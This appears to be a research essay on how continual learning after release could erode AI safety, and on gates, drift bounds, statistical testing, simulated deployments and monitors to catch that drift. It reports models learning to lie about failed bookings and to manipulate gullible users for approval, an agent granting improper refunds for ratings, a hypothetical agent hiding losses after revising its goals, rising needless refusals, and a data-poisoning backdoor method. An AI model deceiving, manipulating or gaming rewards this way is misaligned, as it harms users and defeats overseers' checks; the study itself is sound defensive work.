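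| Douglas | Before 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Good chance that a single model can learn on the job | 2027 or early 2028 |
| Patel | 2026 | A model absorbs a week's approved work into its weights | End of 2027 |
| Sutton | July 2026 | Human-level AI from his own design | About 2031 to 2046 |

Amodei's and Douglas's predictions could both come true even if developers keep freezing the weights. With less than a month of 2026 left, no leading developer appears to sell a general-purpose model whose weights are updated separately for each customer, based on that customer's work.

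Patel's latest date looks much earlier than his previous ones, but it is for an easier milestone, absorbing a week of approved work rather than learning as well as a person. In the same essay he makes the bolder claim that by the end of 2027 AI will improve mainly through use rather than through training before release. That would effectively end freezing, but the evidence so far doesn't show AI close to this. Composer's live training produced gains of a few percent, while new versions doubled the success rate of OpenAI's research agents in seven months. The measures aren't comparable, but live learning would have to become far more productive within about a year for Patel to be right.

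*AI 2027* puts the change even earlier. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain updates its best model's weights daily from January 2027. But OpenBrain at first keeps the model for its own research, much as Subramani and colleagues expect real developers to do. So daily weight updates could begin roughly on the scenario's schedule while customers still use frozen models.

Shared updates like Cursor's will probably spread first to products with millions of users and a quick measure of success. Flagship models seem likely to stay frozen between releases through most of 2027, while the gaps between versions shrink to a few weeks. Updating weights separately for each customer will probably take longer to arrive, unless someone gets much larger gains from much less data. SpaceXAI could prove this forecast wrong sooner than most companies, because it could run Cursor's update loop on a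 flagship Grok model without buying or inventing anything. If many customers then left Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies would within months have to reconsider freezing their models.

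## What learning from use does to a model's safe behaviour

If the leading companies stopped freezing their models, customers would rely on safety training that had to survive everything the models learned afterwards. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* and leave open whether a checkpoint's protections last through long sequences of varied updates. The evidence so far comes mostly from small models and short sequences of updates, plus one well-documented mistake at OpenAI.

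### Four ways for behaviour to drift

The simplest risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning can overwrite safety training stored in the same weights. Refusals may be particularly easy to lose. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. If it learns from customers' work to open with "Sure" instead, little else may stop it from complying with a harmful request.

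The work itself can also reward the wrong behaviour. The developer can remove a training environment that encourages cheating before release, but afterwards the model learns from its employer's measures of success. Just as lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their hours, an agent rewarded for closing sales could become more manipulative. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this might weaken refusals in CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant. When CodeBot refuses to explain a security hole, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who object usually deserve help. After thousands of these exchanges, without any attack, it refuses much less often.

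Reflection could also change an agent's goals. An agent working out how to achieve something will sometimes judge whether a step is worth taking, and it could judge the goals its developer gave it in the same way. Suppose an agent at a pension company has learned to be honest with customers, protect their privacy and keep them calm. It might conclude that all of these are ways to serve customers' welfare, and then hide a bad investment result from someone who would panic. People also revise their values like this, sometimes for the better. A frozen model with no memory loses the conclusion when the session ends, but a model that learns can keep it. This mechanism is the most speculative, and none of the experiments below tests it directly.

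Finally, if copies of a model share what they learn, one copy's bad habit can reach all of them. Some habits would spread better than others, because a copy with the goal of passing its values to future versions has a reason to produce data that does so, unlike a copy that is merely careless with spreadsheets. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible route, called subliminal learning. A model can pick up a trait from another model by training on unrelated material that the other produced, such as lists of numbers, if both started from the same base model, as copies of one product do.

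### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers currently give a model most of its abilities first and then train it to behave safely. Where the two conflict, the model tends to follow the later training, which some safety researchers call the last-mover advantage. If the model keeps learning from its customers, that learning comes after the safety training and so gains the advantage.

There is some direct evidence that the order of training matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites an experiment with two rounds of training, one for safety and one for an ordinary task. Models lost more of their safety when the ordinary task came second.

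Other protections also depend on the model not learning after release. A developer might leave details of dangerous pathogens out of the pre-training data, but a model that keeps learning during use could acquire them later.

The developer could repeat the safety training after every update, so that it again comes after everything else the model has learned. Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that the reinforcement learning that aligns a model is too expensive to repeat in full. A much shorter round would cost far less, but researchers who have tried this report mixed results.

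### Harmless lessons, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a customer can damage a model's safety training without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got a 5, the most harmful score.

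| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding examples of safe refusals to the Alpaca data helped only up to a point. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times its original rate.

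Those models are old, and each had only one round of training. Two studies from 2026 looked at several rounds in a row. Guo and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-Chat medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score combines refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it from 91.4 to 43.6 but raised the model's average score on the three subjects from 38.2 to 62.7, so a company that checked only how well the model did its job would have missed the decline in safety.

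SafeAnchor, their remedy, works in three stages:

1. It uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions of change in the weights matter most for safe behaviour.
2. During training, it removes most of the part of each update that points in those directions.
3. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have fallen more than 5% below their original rate, the model gets a short round of extra safety training.

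This kept the safety score at 85.2 after three updates, which is a good result, and reduced performance only slightly, since the subject score still reached 61.4. But 85.2 is 93.2% of the model's original safety score. If safety kept falling at the same rate, the score would be about 45 after thirty updates, close to the score after three updates without protection. A model on Cursor's schedule gets thirty updates in less than a week, although each would be far smaller than training on medicine.

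Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two newer small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on programming, summarising German news and answering science questions, in all six possible orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests after the training than before it, and the size of the increase depended heavily on which task came last.

They then mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000. Teaching Mistral to copy safe answers left harmful compliance 51.1 percentage points below its starting level, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose by 53.4 points. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Training it instead to match the original model's probabilities on the same examples left harmful compliance 5.4 points below the starting level and needless refusals 5.1 points above. The methods scored about the same on the three tasks, so a developer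 has to measure harmful compliance and needless refusals separately.

### Learning what users reward

Training on users' approval can teach a model to misbehave, beyond the accidental weakening of safety training that harmless examples can cause. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they used the ratings to update the model's weights, then ran the next round with the updated model.

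In one setting, the model had to book a flight but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

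In another setting, users described problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Only 2% were gullible and would reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, which isn't surprising. If the model gave harmful encouragement in half its conversations with gullible users and in none of the others, only 1% of all conversations would be harmful, and a test without gullible users would include no harmful conversations.

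Adding ordinary safety data didn't stop the model from manipulating people, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still manipulative. The experiments show that a small minority of users can be enough to teach a model this behaviour, but not how often real users would do so, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable.

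OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best real example. It changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the flattery worse.

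A made-up example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight that training gives to approval, the totals are

honest: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The model learns to flatter when *w* is above 0.4. Two changes that would each raise *w* from 0 to 0.25 on their own both pass their tests, but together they raise *w* to 0.5, which is above the threshold.

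OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not test for it. It finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then rolled the update back, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial users like the model.

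OpenAI made this mistake with one update that people had tested and discussed. If it had been updating the model every five hours, it would have released about ten more updates between the Friday and the Sunday, each based partly on users' reactions to the flattery.

Feedback richer than a thumbs-up might help. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a form of self-distillation, the method Patel favours, in which the teacher sees the user's next message. If someone replies "that's the wrong invoice", the teacher can work out what the answer should have been. But according to the paper, the method can't by itself tell an honest correction from an attacker's.

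### Agents that learn from their own experience

A model can also become less safe with no user involved. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute-Zero, a system in which a model learns by solving programming problems it sets itself. They ran it for 200 training steps and tested the model on harmful requests every ten. Its answers became steadily less safe, even though the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers in one model only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. That model started as a base model, which normally hasn't had the post-training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so a carefully trained product might stay safer.

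Shao and colleagues also found large changes in agents whose weights stayed fixed. They had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through software repairs for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. With those notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. This is more direct evidence about notes than Pacchiardi and colleagues had when they called such failures plausible. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised refusals only to 66.9%.

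Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds. Its safe behaviour was stable until round 60, then abruptly collapsed. The cause was clear from the logs. The agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The exact shape of the collapse is uncertain because Shao and colleagues measured safety with only ten test questions at a time.

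*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models that accumulated experience from tasks on simulated websites. The success rate of attacks on them either increased over time or rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

If an agent keeps notes, its behaviour can drift even when its weights are frozen, although someone could at least find and delete a note such as "refunds earn high ratings".

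### Clean data that activates a hidden fault

A developer that trains on customers' work would want to screen the data first. Clarke and colleagues show why checking each batch separately may not be enough. They told the small open model Qwen3-8B always to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German, so the data looked harmless.

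They then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for other people. The new copy gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the comparison questions. Training longer on the Michael lists alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers. Adding the ordinary lists to the harmless-looking Michael lists had created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

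Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. In simplified form, suppose the model learns how strongly to favour German as

German = *a* × (number task) + *b* × (Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the Michael lists both are always present, so the model learns only that *a* + *b* = 1. Training tends to give the credit to the task, making *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0. An ordinary question from Michael involves no number task, so the model answers in English. The clean lists have the task without Michael or the influence of German, which forces *a* to 0. Then *b* must be 1, and Michael's name is enough.

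The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was weaker. The researchers used examples of a model cheating on tests, each with an instruction that only passing the test mattered. Developers sometimes include such an instruction to keep a model from cheating when the instruction is absent. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When the examples made up a fifth of an otherwise clean dataset, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under ordinary instructions didn't change, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

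The attack needs a trigger, enough poisoned examples, and clean data that closely resembles them. It doesn't work with unrelated data. But a shared update could easily meet these conditions, since thousands of customers send similar requests. An attacker could contribute the poisoned examples and rely on other customers to supply the clean data.

### How test results age

A simple calculation shows why frequent updates are a problem even if each one is very safe. Suppose every update has an independent 0.1% chance of making the model worse in a way that its tests miss. A developer that releases one version a month has a 0.1% chance of such a fault each month. A developer that updates every five hours makes 144 updates in 30 days, and its chance of at least one fault is

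1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 13%

However, a five-hour update changes the model much less than a month of training does. If risk is proportional to the size of the change, each small update carries 1/144 of a month's risk, and the monthly total is still about 0.1%. The truth could lie in between. The last column below assumes that risk grows with the square root of an update's size, so an update a hundredth as large is a tenth as risky.

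| Schedule | Same risk per update | Risk proportional to size | Square-root case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Daily | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Every five hours | 13% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The experiments don't settle which column is closest. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates, which make each training step bigger, generally did more damage, and the slow decline in Absolute-Zero also suggests that small steps each do a little harm. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps on harmless data. The risks from successive updates are also unlikely to be independent. If a reward encourages flattery, every update that uses it pushes the model toward flattery, and tests that miss the problem once will probably miss it again.

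Small updates can also be harder to test, because each change may be too small to notice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the smallest change tests can reliably detect is a few percentage points. Suppose the limit is 3 points and each update lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 0.05 points. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one will never detect a difference, yet the refusal rate will have fallen 7.2 points after a month. Comparing each version with the original checkpoint would reveal the change after about 12 days.

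Even that can fail if the test uses the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of the models reasons before answering, and it seemed to behave normally until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A customer who turned reasoning off to save money could get much worse behaviour than tests run with reasoning on had shown. An average over all Kaplan's questions would also have missed the drift, because only some kinds of behaviour changed.

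### How continual learning could make models safer

A developer that can update its model every few hours can also fix a fault within hours, but how much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. In the worst case from the calculation above, the monthly developer has a 0.1% chance of a fault that lasts 30 days, an average of 43 minutes of faulty behaviour a month. The five-hourly developer expects 0.144 faults a month, so it does equally well only if it fixes each one within five hours. If the risk is proportional to the size of the update, the frequent schedule does far better. But a developer that freezes its models can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o.

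Cursor has argued from its own experience that live users can help by objecting to cheating that would have gotten past a simulation. This works when the cheating produces a broken program, but not for the failed flight booking, where users rewarded the model for hiding the problem.

Alignment training could itself become continuous. When an agent behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, the developer could train it on a better response that day instead of adding another line to its instructions. Researchers already use continual learning methods to protect safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies them to training on customer-supplied data, some of which may be harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report that one of its methods made the model comply less with harmful requests while still learning the customer's task.

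However, new safety training can erase the effects of earlier safety training, just as other training can. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to deal with three risks in turn. After the last round, the model responded safely to 94% of prompts about the third risk. But it gave toxic responses to 85% of prompts about the first, compared with 43% for a model trained on that risk alone. A developer that corrected each day's failure without rechecking last month's could end up fixing the same failures repeatedly.

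Some of the benefits don't require changing the model. *LiSA* (2026) describes a filter that decides whether to allow each request and learns from mistakes that users report. The method turns these reports into written policies, applies a broad policy only when enough evidence supports it, and leaves the underlying filter fixed. Written memories also give a monitoring system something to read besides the agent's actions. An honest agent can explain what it did last week better if it remembers it.

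Chan is hopeful that the right kind of continual learning would avoid many of these problems. Large models forget less than small ones, and people learn new facts every day without losing their basic values. Perhaps a model could also keep its core values stable while everything else changed. Existing methods for preventing forgetting don't do this. Guo and colleagues tried two of them on their medicine, law and programming sequence. The model's general knowledge hardly declined with either method, or even with no protection, but its safety score fell from 91.4 to 52.1 with one method and to 48.7 with the other.

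## Safety work to prepare before models learn after release

The usual methods for preventing forgetting did little for Llama's safety score, so developers will need other safeguards before they let models learn from customers. Some are already in products, while others have worked only on small networks or exist only as proposals.

### Keeping what agents learn readable

The most developed safeguard is to have agents learn through written notes wherever possible, because people can correct or delete the notes while the model's weights stay as the developer tested them. Subramani and colleagues would like future agents to resemble Claude Code, which stores its memories as ordinary text that people can edit freely and has to take a visible step to write one.

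Storing an agent's memories in plain text doesn't make the agent fully transparent. It might keep clear notes about a client but choose among them with a numerical search that nobody can follow, or act on a note without mentioning it in its reasoning. Subramani and colleagues therefore want designers to make the search and the use of memories readable too.

A deleted note can also come back. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report on a personal health assistant called Kicker, describes a test in which researchers deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the system had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry had reappeared. The source material and conversation history were still there, so the system could extract the same fact again. The test didn't cover the system's more thorough way to forget a person, which clears summaries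 and cancels pending background work.

Notes won't hold everything an agent needs to learn. Prompt optimisation can extend them: a second model looks at the agent's attempts and their scores, then rewrites the agent's instructions in plain language. Biddulph and Carroll, who studied the method in 2026, accept that it doesn't perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights. Subramani and colleagues suggest combining the two and keeping the lessons that matter most for safety in text. A sales agent could learn the product range through its weights, while its rules about what it may promise customers stayed in instructions that a manager can read. But nobody has shown how to separate the two kinds of lesson, so if exaggeration increases sales, the weight updates that teach the agent the product range may also teach it to exaggerate.

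This work is worth doing early because the first kind of memory to arrive may be hard to replace. That prediction is based on an analogy with today's readable reasoning, not on a study, but acting on it has little downside because customers already find notes useful.

### Deciding which updates to release

If the weights change, the developer needs a gate, a procedure for deciding whether an updated model may replace the current one. Cursor's automatic tests are a gate, and so are the checks used to approve changes to an agent's notes or instructions.

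The simplest gate accepts any edit that raises the average score. *SAGE* (2026), which studies agents that edit their own skills, finds two faults in this rule. An average can hide permanent losses, because an edit that fixes 12 tasks and breaks 8 still raises it. And if an agent tries many edits on a small, noisy set of tasks, the edit with the best score was probably lucky. SAGE compares results task by task, penalises losses more heavily than it rewards wins, and accepts an edit only when the wins are statistically reliable. A cautious gate would reject the edit that fixes 12 tasks and breaks 8, because if wins and losses were equally likely, an edit would still get at least 12 wins out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

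In *Safe Personal RSI*, Kicker's researchers tested a gate on two deliberately risky changes to an assistant's instructions, one of which encouraged it to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf. Over repeated attempts with three models, the gate rejected 20 of 21 updates, 12 for safety and 8 because they made the assistant less useful. A gate that rejected everything would have scored 21, so a useful gate must also accept good updates. In a separate experiment, this one accepted a repaired set of instructions that cut violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none, and the assistant completed every legitimate task. However, a broad rule written by hand did just as well, and the paper offers no statistical guarantee.

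Even a strict gate protects only the abilities it tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that harm to other abilities may go unnoticed. Developers can catch some of this harm by introducing an update gradually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. In shadow mode, the new version receives real requests but can't send emails, change files or do anything else with lasting effects. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first, and the system automatically restores the old one if, say, policy violations jump. These stages take time, because a canary release that lasts only a few hours will miss a fault that shows up after three days of use.

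Investigators need good logs when something goes wrong. Qi, Li and colleagues propose that each log identify the exact model, instructions and tools, and record every tool call, permission check and human approval. For a model that learns, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would also log what it learned from use. The developer can then restore an earlier checkpoint, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that this restores only the software. A rollback can't repair an object that a robot has crushed or recall an email or payment that an office agent has sent.

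### Limiting how far a model drifts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes drift bounds. A model in use would have to stay within a measurable distance of its tested version, and going further would trigger a new evaluation. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, have the developer state in advance which questions an update may affect, then count the decisions that change anywhere else. They call this leakage:

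λ(*E*) = P(*f*₀ and *f*₁ decide differently | *x* is outside *E*)

Here *E* is the declared area, *f*₀ is the current model, *f*₁ is the updated model and *x* is a request. The developer can measure leakage on ordinary traffic because the measurement doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many answers it was not meant to change. After training on 2,000 medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Its accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so a test of average accuracy would not have revealed a problem, even though 7.7% of its non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong. Another update was meant to teach the model to classify science and technology news as business. Business was always option C in the training questions, and the model partly learned to choose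 C, even on questions unrelated to news.

Usama and Qadir found that leakage closely followed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' answers outside the declared area. They therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new task + β × D_KL(*f*₀ ‖ *f*₁)

A larger β keeps the updated model closer to the old one. With LoRA, this cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for medical and legal updates and for a version of the news update with shuffled answer options. These updates could then pass a 5% leakage limit after tests on a few hundred to a few thousand prompts. On one of two models, the penalty also removed part of the small medical gain the update was meant to produce.

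The method works for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions, but not yet for a chatbot. Processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches was enough to alter the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended answers, so no update could pass. Leakage also accumulates across updates. If each update may change 5% of decisions outside its declared area, then in the worst case 20 updates could change all the decisions outside those areas, making the guarantee worthless. At one update every five hours, 20 updates take about four days.

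### The number of test prompts

Rare harmful behaviour takes far more testing. Imagine that a model gives an unsafe answer to 0.1% of the prompts in a test, and the developer wants to know if an update has doubled that to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The number of prompts it needs for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 18,500

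The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% detection rate. With this many prompts, the old version would give about 18 unsafe answers and the new one about 37, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

A developer that updates every five hours makes 4.8 updates a day, so it needs about 89,000 prompts a day for this one behaviour. Even if none of its 144 updates in 30 days does any harm, 5% of them, or about seven a month, will fail the test. Each false alarm could hold up a release while someone investigates. Cutting these to about one a year would take roughly 50,000 prompts per version, or 240,000 a day.

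The person or program that judges the answers makes mistakes too. If it wrongly marks another 0.1% of answers as unsafe, the developer has to tell a 0.2% rate of unsafe answers from a 0.3% rate, and needs about 31,000 prompts instead of 18,500.

A large company could afford this for a shared update. It could also save money by testing only one version a day, if it accepted that a fault might last until the next test. Separate weights for each customer are much harder to check this way. With 1,000 customers and one update a day for each, testing a single behaviour would take 18.5 million prompts a day.

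Usama and Qadir also require the developer to test later models with either fresh prompts or a much stricter standard, because releasing only versions that pass a particular test makes them depend partly on that test's results. Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. In their simulations, a developer that recalculated an ordinary 5% test after every five samples, and stopped as soon as the update passed, wrongly approved 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit. Usama and Qadir instead use tests designed for repeated checking, which kept that error rate below 5%.

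### Comparing with the original release

Detecting a slow decline in safety takes far fewer prompts if the developer compares each version with the original release rather than with the previous update. If each update raises the rate of unsafe answers by 0.002 percentage points, the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% after 50 updates, or about ten days. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting the increase since the original release. The latest version differs from the previous one by only 0.002 points, and detecting that difference would take about 61 million prompts per version.

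Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be approved for being almost as good as an existing one, and a later drug for being almost as good as the new one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) shows how the same thing can happen to software. The X-ray software finds 94% of collapsed lungs. If a regulator lets each update find one percentage point fewer than the last, provided it wrongly flags fewer healthy patients, five approvals that all follow the rules could lower that to 89%.

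Comparing every update with the original release prevents that slide, but if the software improves to 97%, a later version could fall back to 94% and still pass. A developer would do better to compare each update with both the original and the current version. Even then, across thousands of tests, a bad update will eventually pass by chance.

One remedy is to limit the total risk of wrongly approving an update and give each successive update a smaller share of it. With a 5% limit, the risk can be 3% for the first update, 0.03% for the tenth and 0.0003% for the hundredth, so that the sum never exceeds 5% however many updates follow. Later updates then need stronger evidence to pass the gate. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a shrinking allowance like this and acknowledges that its gate may block changes indefinitely.

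In simulations by Feng and colleagues, two policies that controlled such errors kept bio-creep down and still approved most useful changes. Both policies assumed that the patient population stayed constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier protections of this kind don't guarantee their error rates when the data change over time. A chatbot's users and their requests change constantly, so its developer couldn't rely on those guarantees.

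### Simulating months of use

Tests of each new version show how a model behaves now, but not how it will behave after another month of learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the whole path, because nobody can fully retest a system that changes often and differently for each user. They propose long simulated deployments. For a claims agent at an insurer, an evaluator could do this:

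1. Simulated customers and supervisors send the agent work and react to what it does.
2. The agent learns from their reactions just as it would in use.
3. After each simulated week, the evaluator switches the learning off, tests the agent's abilities and safety, and switches the learning back on.
4. The evaluator repeats the whole six months with different customers, some of whom try to corrupt the agent.

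The pause in step 3 keeps the agent from learning from the test itself. The agent may still realise that the whole insurer is simulated, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that it could then behave strategically. The testing also takes many prompts. With 18,500 at each of 26 weekly pauses, one simulated deployment needs 481,000 prompts to follow one rare behaviour.

The results can then be used to train a monitor, a separate model that forecasts how the agent will change. Given the agent's current state and upcoming work, the monitor might predict the agent's refusal rate a month later, with an estimate of the uncertainty. The insurer could then step in before the agent became unsafe. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite only one example, a much simpler one in which Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up within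 a single session.

Forecasts may fail because some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially. If the first difference is *d*₀, the difference after time *t* is roughly

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ × e^(λ*t*)

where λ is now the rate of growth and is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose that the gap between the agent's real state and the monitor's estimate doubles every week. After ten weeks, it is about a thousand times as large. Measuring the agent's state a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only another ten weeks. Weather forecasters face the same limit even though they know the equations. Short forecasts can still be useful, so a monitor that was reliable for two weeks would help a developer that tested its agents thoroughly every week.

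Simulations can also miss some of the behaviors an agent might settle into. A system can have several attractors, which are stable patterns it tends to move toward once it gets close to them. One copy of the claims agent might meet customers who praise careful explanations, explain more, and become consistently careful, while another might meet customers who praise speed and end up approving claims it has barely read. In both cases, the agent's habit brings more of the feedback that reinforces it.

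Simulated deployments can reveal a bad outcome, but no number of good runs can rule one out. If 300 simulated deployments all end well, up to about 1% of real ones could still end badly, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 customers, that would be as many as 100 bad agents. This calculation assumes that the simulated customers resemble the real ones, but an attacker can behave differently and search for the rare sequence of requests that leads to a bad outcome.

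Some designs might make agents easier to predict. In a contractive design, each update brings nearby versions of a model closer together. If every update halved the difference between two copies, ten updates would reduce it to about a thousandth. Contraction would prevent chaos, but customers who paid for separate weights might object if their agents kept converging. Developers could also limit how much an agent learns between checks, or automatically pause its learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

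Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose systems may be unable to avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Nobody has built simulated deployments and monitors that cover a wide range of work. Evaluators could start studying these problems now with agents that keep notes, because those agents already change with experience and customers already use them.

### Training a character that lasts

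Developers could also try to give a model values that survive later learning. Character training teaches a model to keep the same values and manner across different tasks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount of character training before each daily release. Short rounds of safety training have had mixed results, so this may not be enough.

It would be better if a model's character didn't need daily repair. Subramani and colleagues hope for training that makes this character much harder to override, even for someone who trains the model's weights directly. They don't claim that anyone has achieved this.

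They do suggest a way to find out which values are likely to last. A researcher gives a model a list of principles, asks what it would change, and passes the revised list to a fresh copy. This continues until the copies stop making changes. In a tougher version, the researcher also trains the model on its own revisions, much as a model that learns after release might train on its own conclusions. A list that tells an agent always to be honest with customers and always to keep them calm might change more than a list whose principles don't conflict. Developers could then resolve the conflict before release instead of leaving it to the agent.

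A model's list of principles could be stable and still include ones its developer would reject. A lasting character would also make some mistakes harder to correct. Developers change a model's values by training it, and training that protects those values from changes by customers might also protect them from the developer's corrections.

### Checking the model's internal workings

Every test of behaviour covers only a few of the requests people might make. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour are still there after an update. Researchers can sometimes link a pattern of activity inside a network, known as a feature, to something the model does. If 50 features produced a model's refusals, a developer could check those 50 after every batch of updates and might see them weaken before the model started to comply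 with harmful requests.

The tools for this aren't ready. Current methods describe a model whose weights are fixed, and no mature method can follow a feature through a million updates. The checks would also have to run automatically and take little compute to keep pace with a model that changes every few hours. Even a good tool could give false reassurance, because the 50 features might remain intact while the model learned a way to comply that bypassed them.

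The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests building models with separate parts, so that the part responsible for safe behaviour stays fixed while another part learns. This might make the checks easier, since nobody would need to track features in the fixed part. But the fixed part would still receive information from the part that learns. If the learning part became worse at recognising dangerous requests, the model might stop refusing some of them, even though the fixed part hadn't changed.

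### Mathematical limits on the weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* tries to prove that no update can break a stated requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a range for each weight so that the model meets the requirement as long as every weight stays within its range. If a weight's range is 0.47 to 0.55 and an update would move it to 0.60, the method sets it to 0.55 instead. This works whatever data the update came from.

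They tested the method on very small systems. One network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, had two small convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image, and one further layer. In ResNet18, a larger image network, they updated only the final layer after the first task. In the language model experiments, they trained a single layer on each model's numerical summary of a text to detect hate speech or judge whether a review was positive. The language models themselves never changed, so the proofs don't cover updates to a chatbot's weights.

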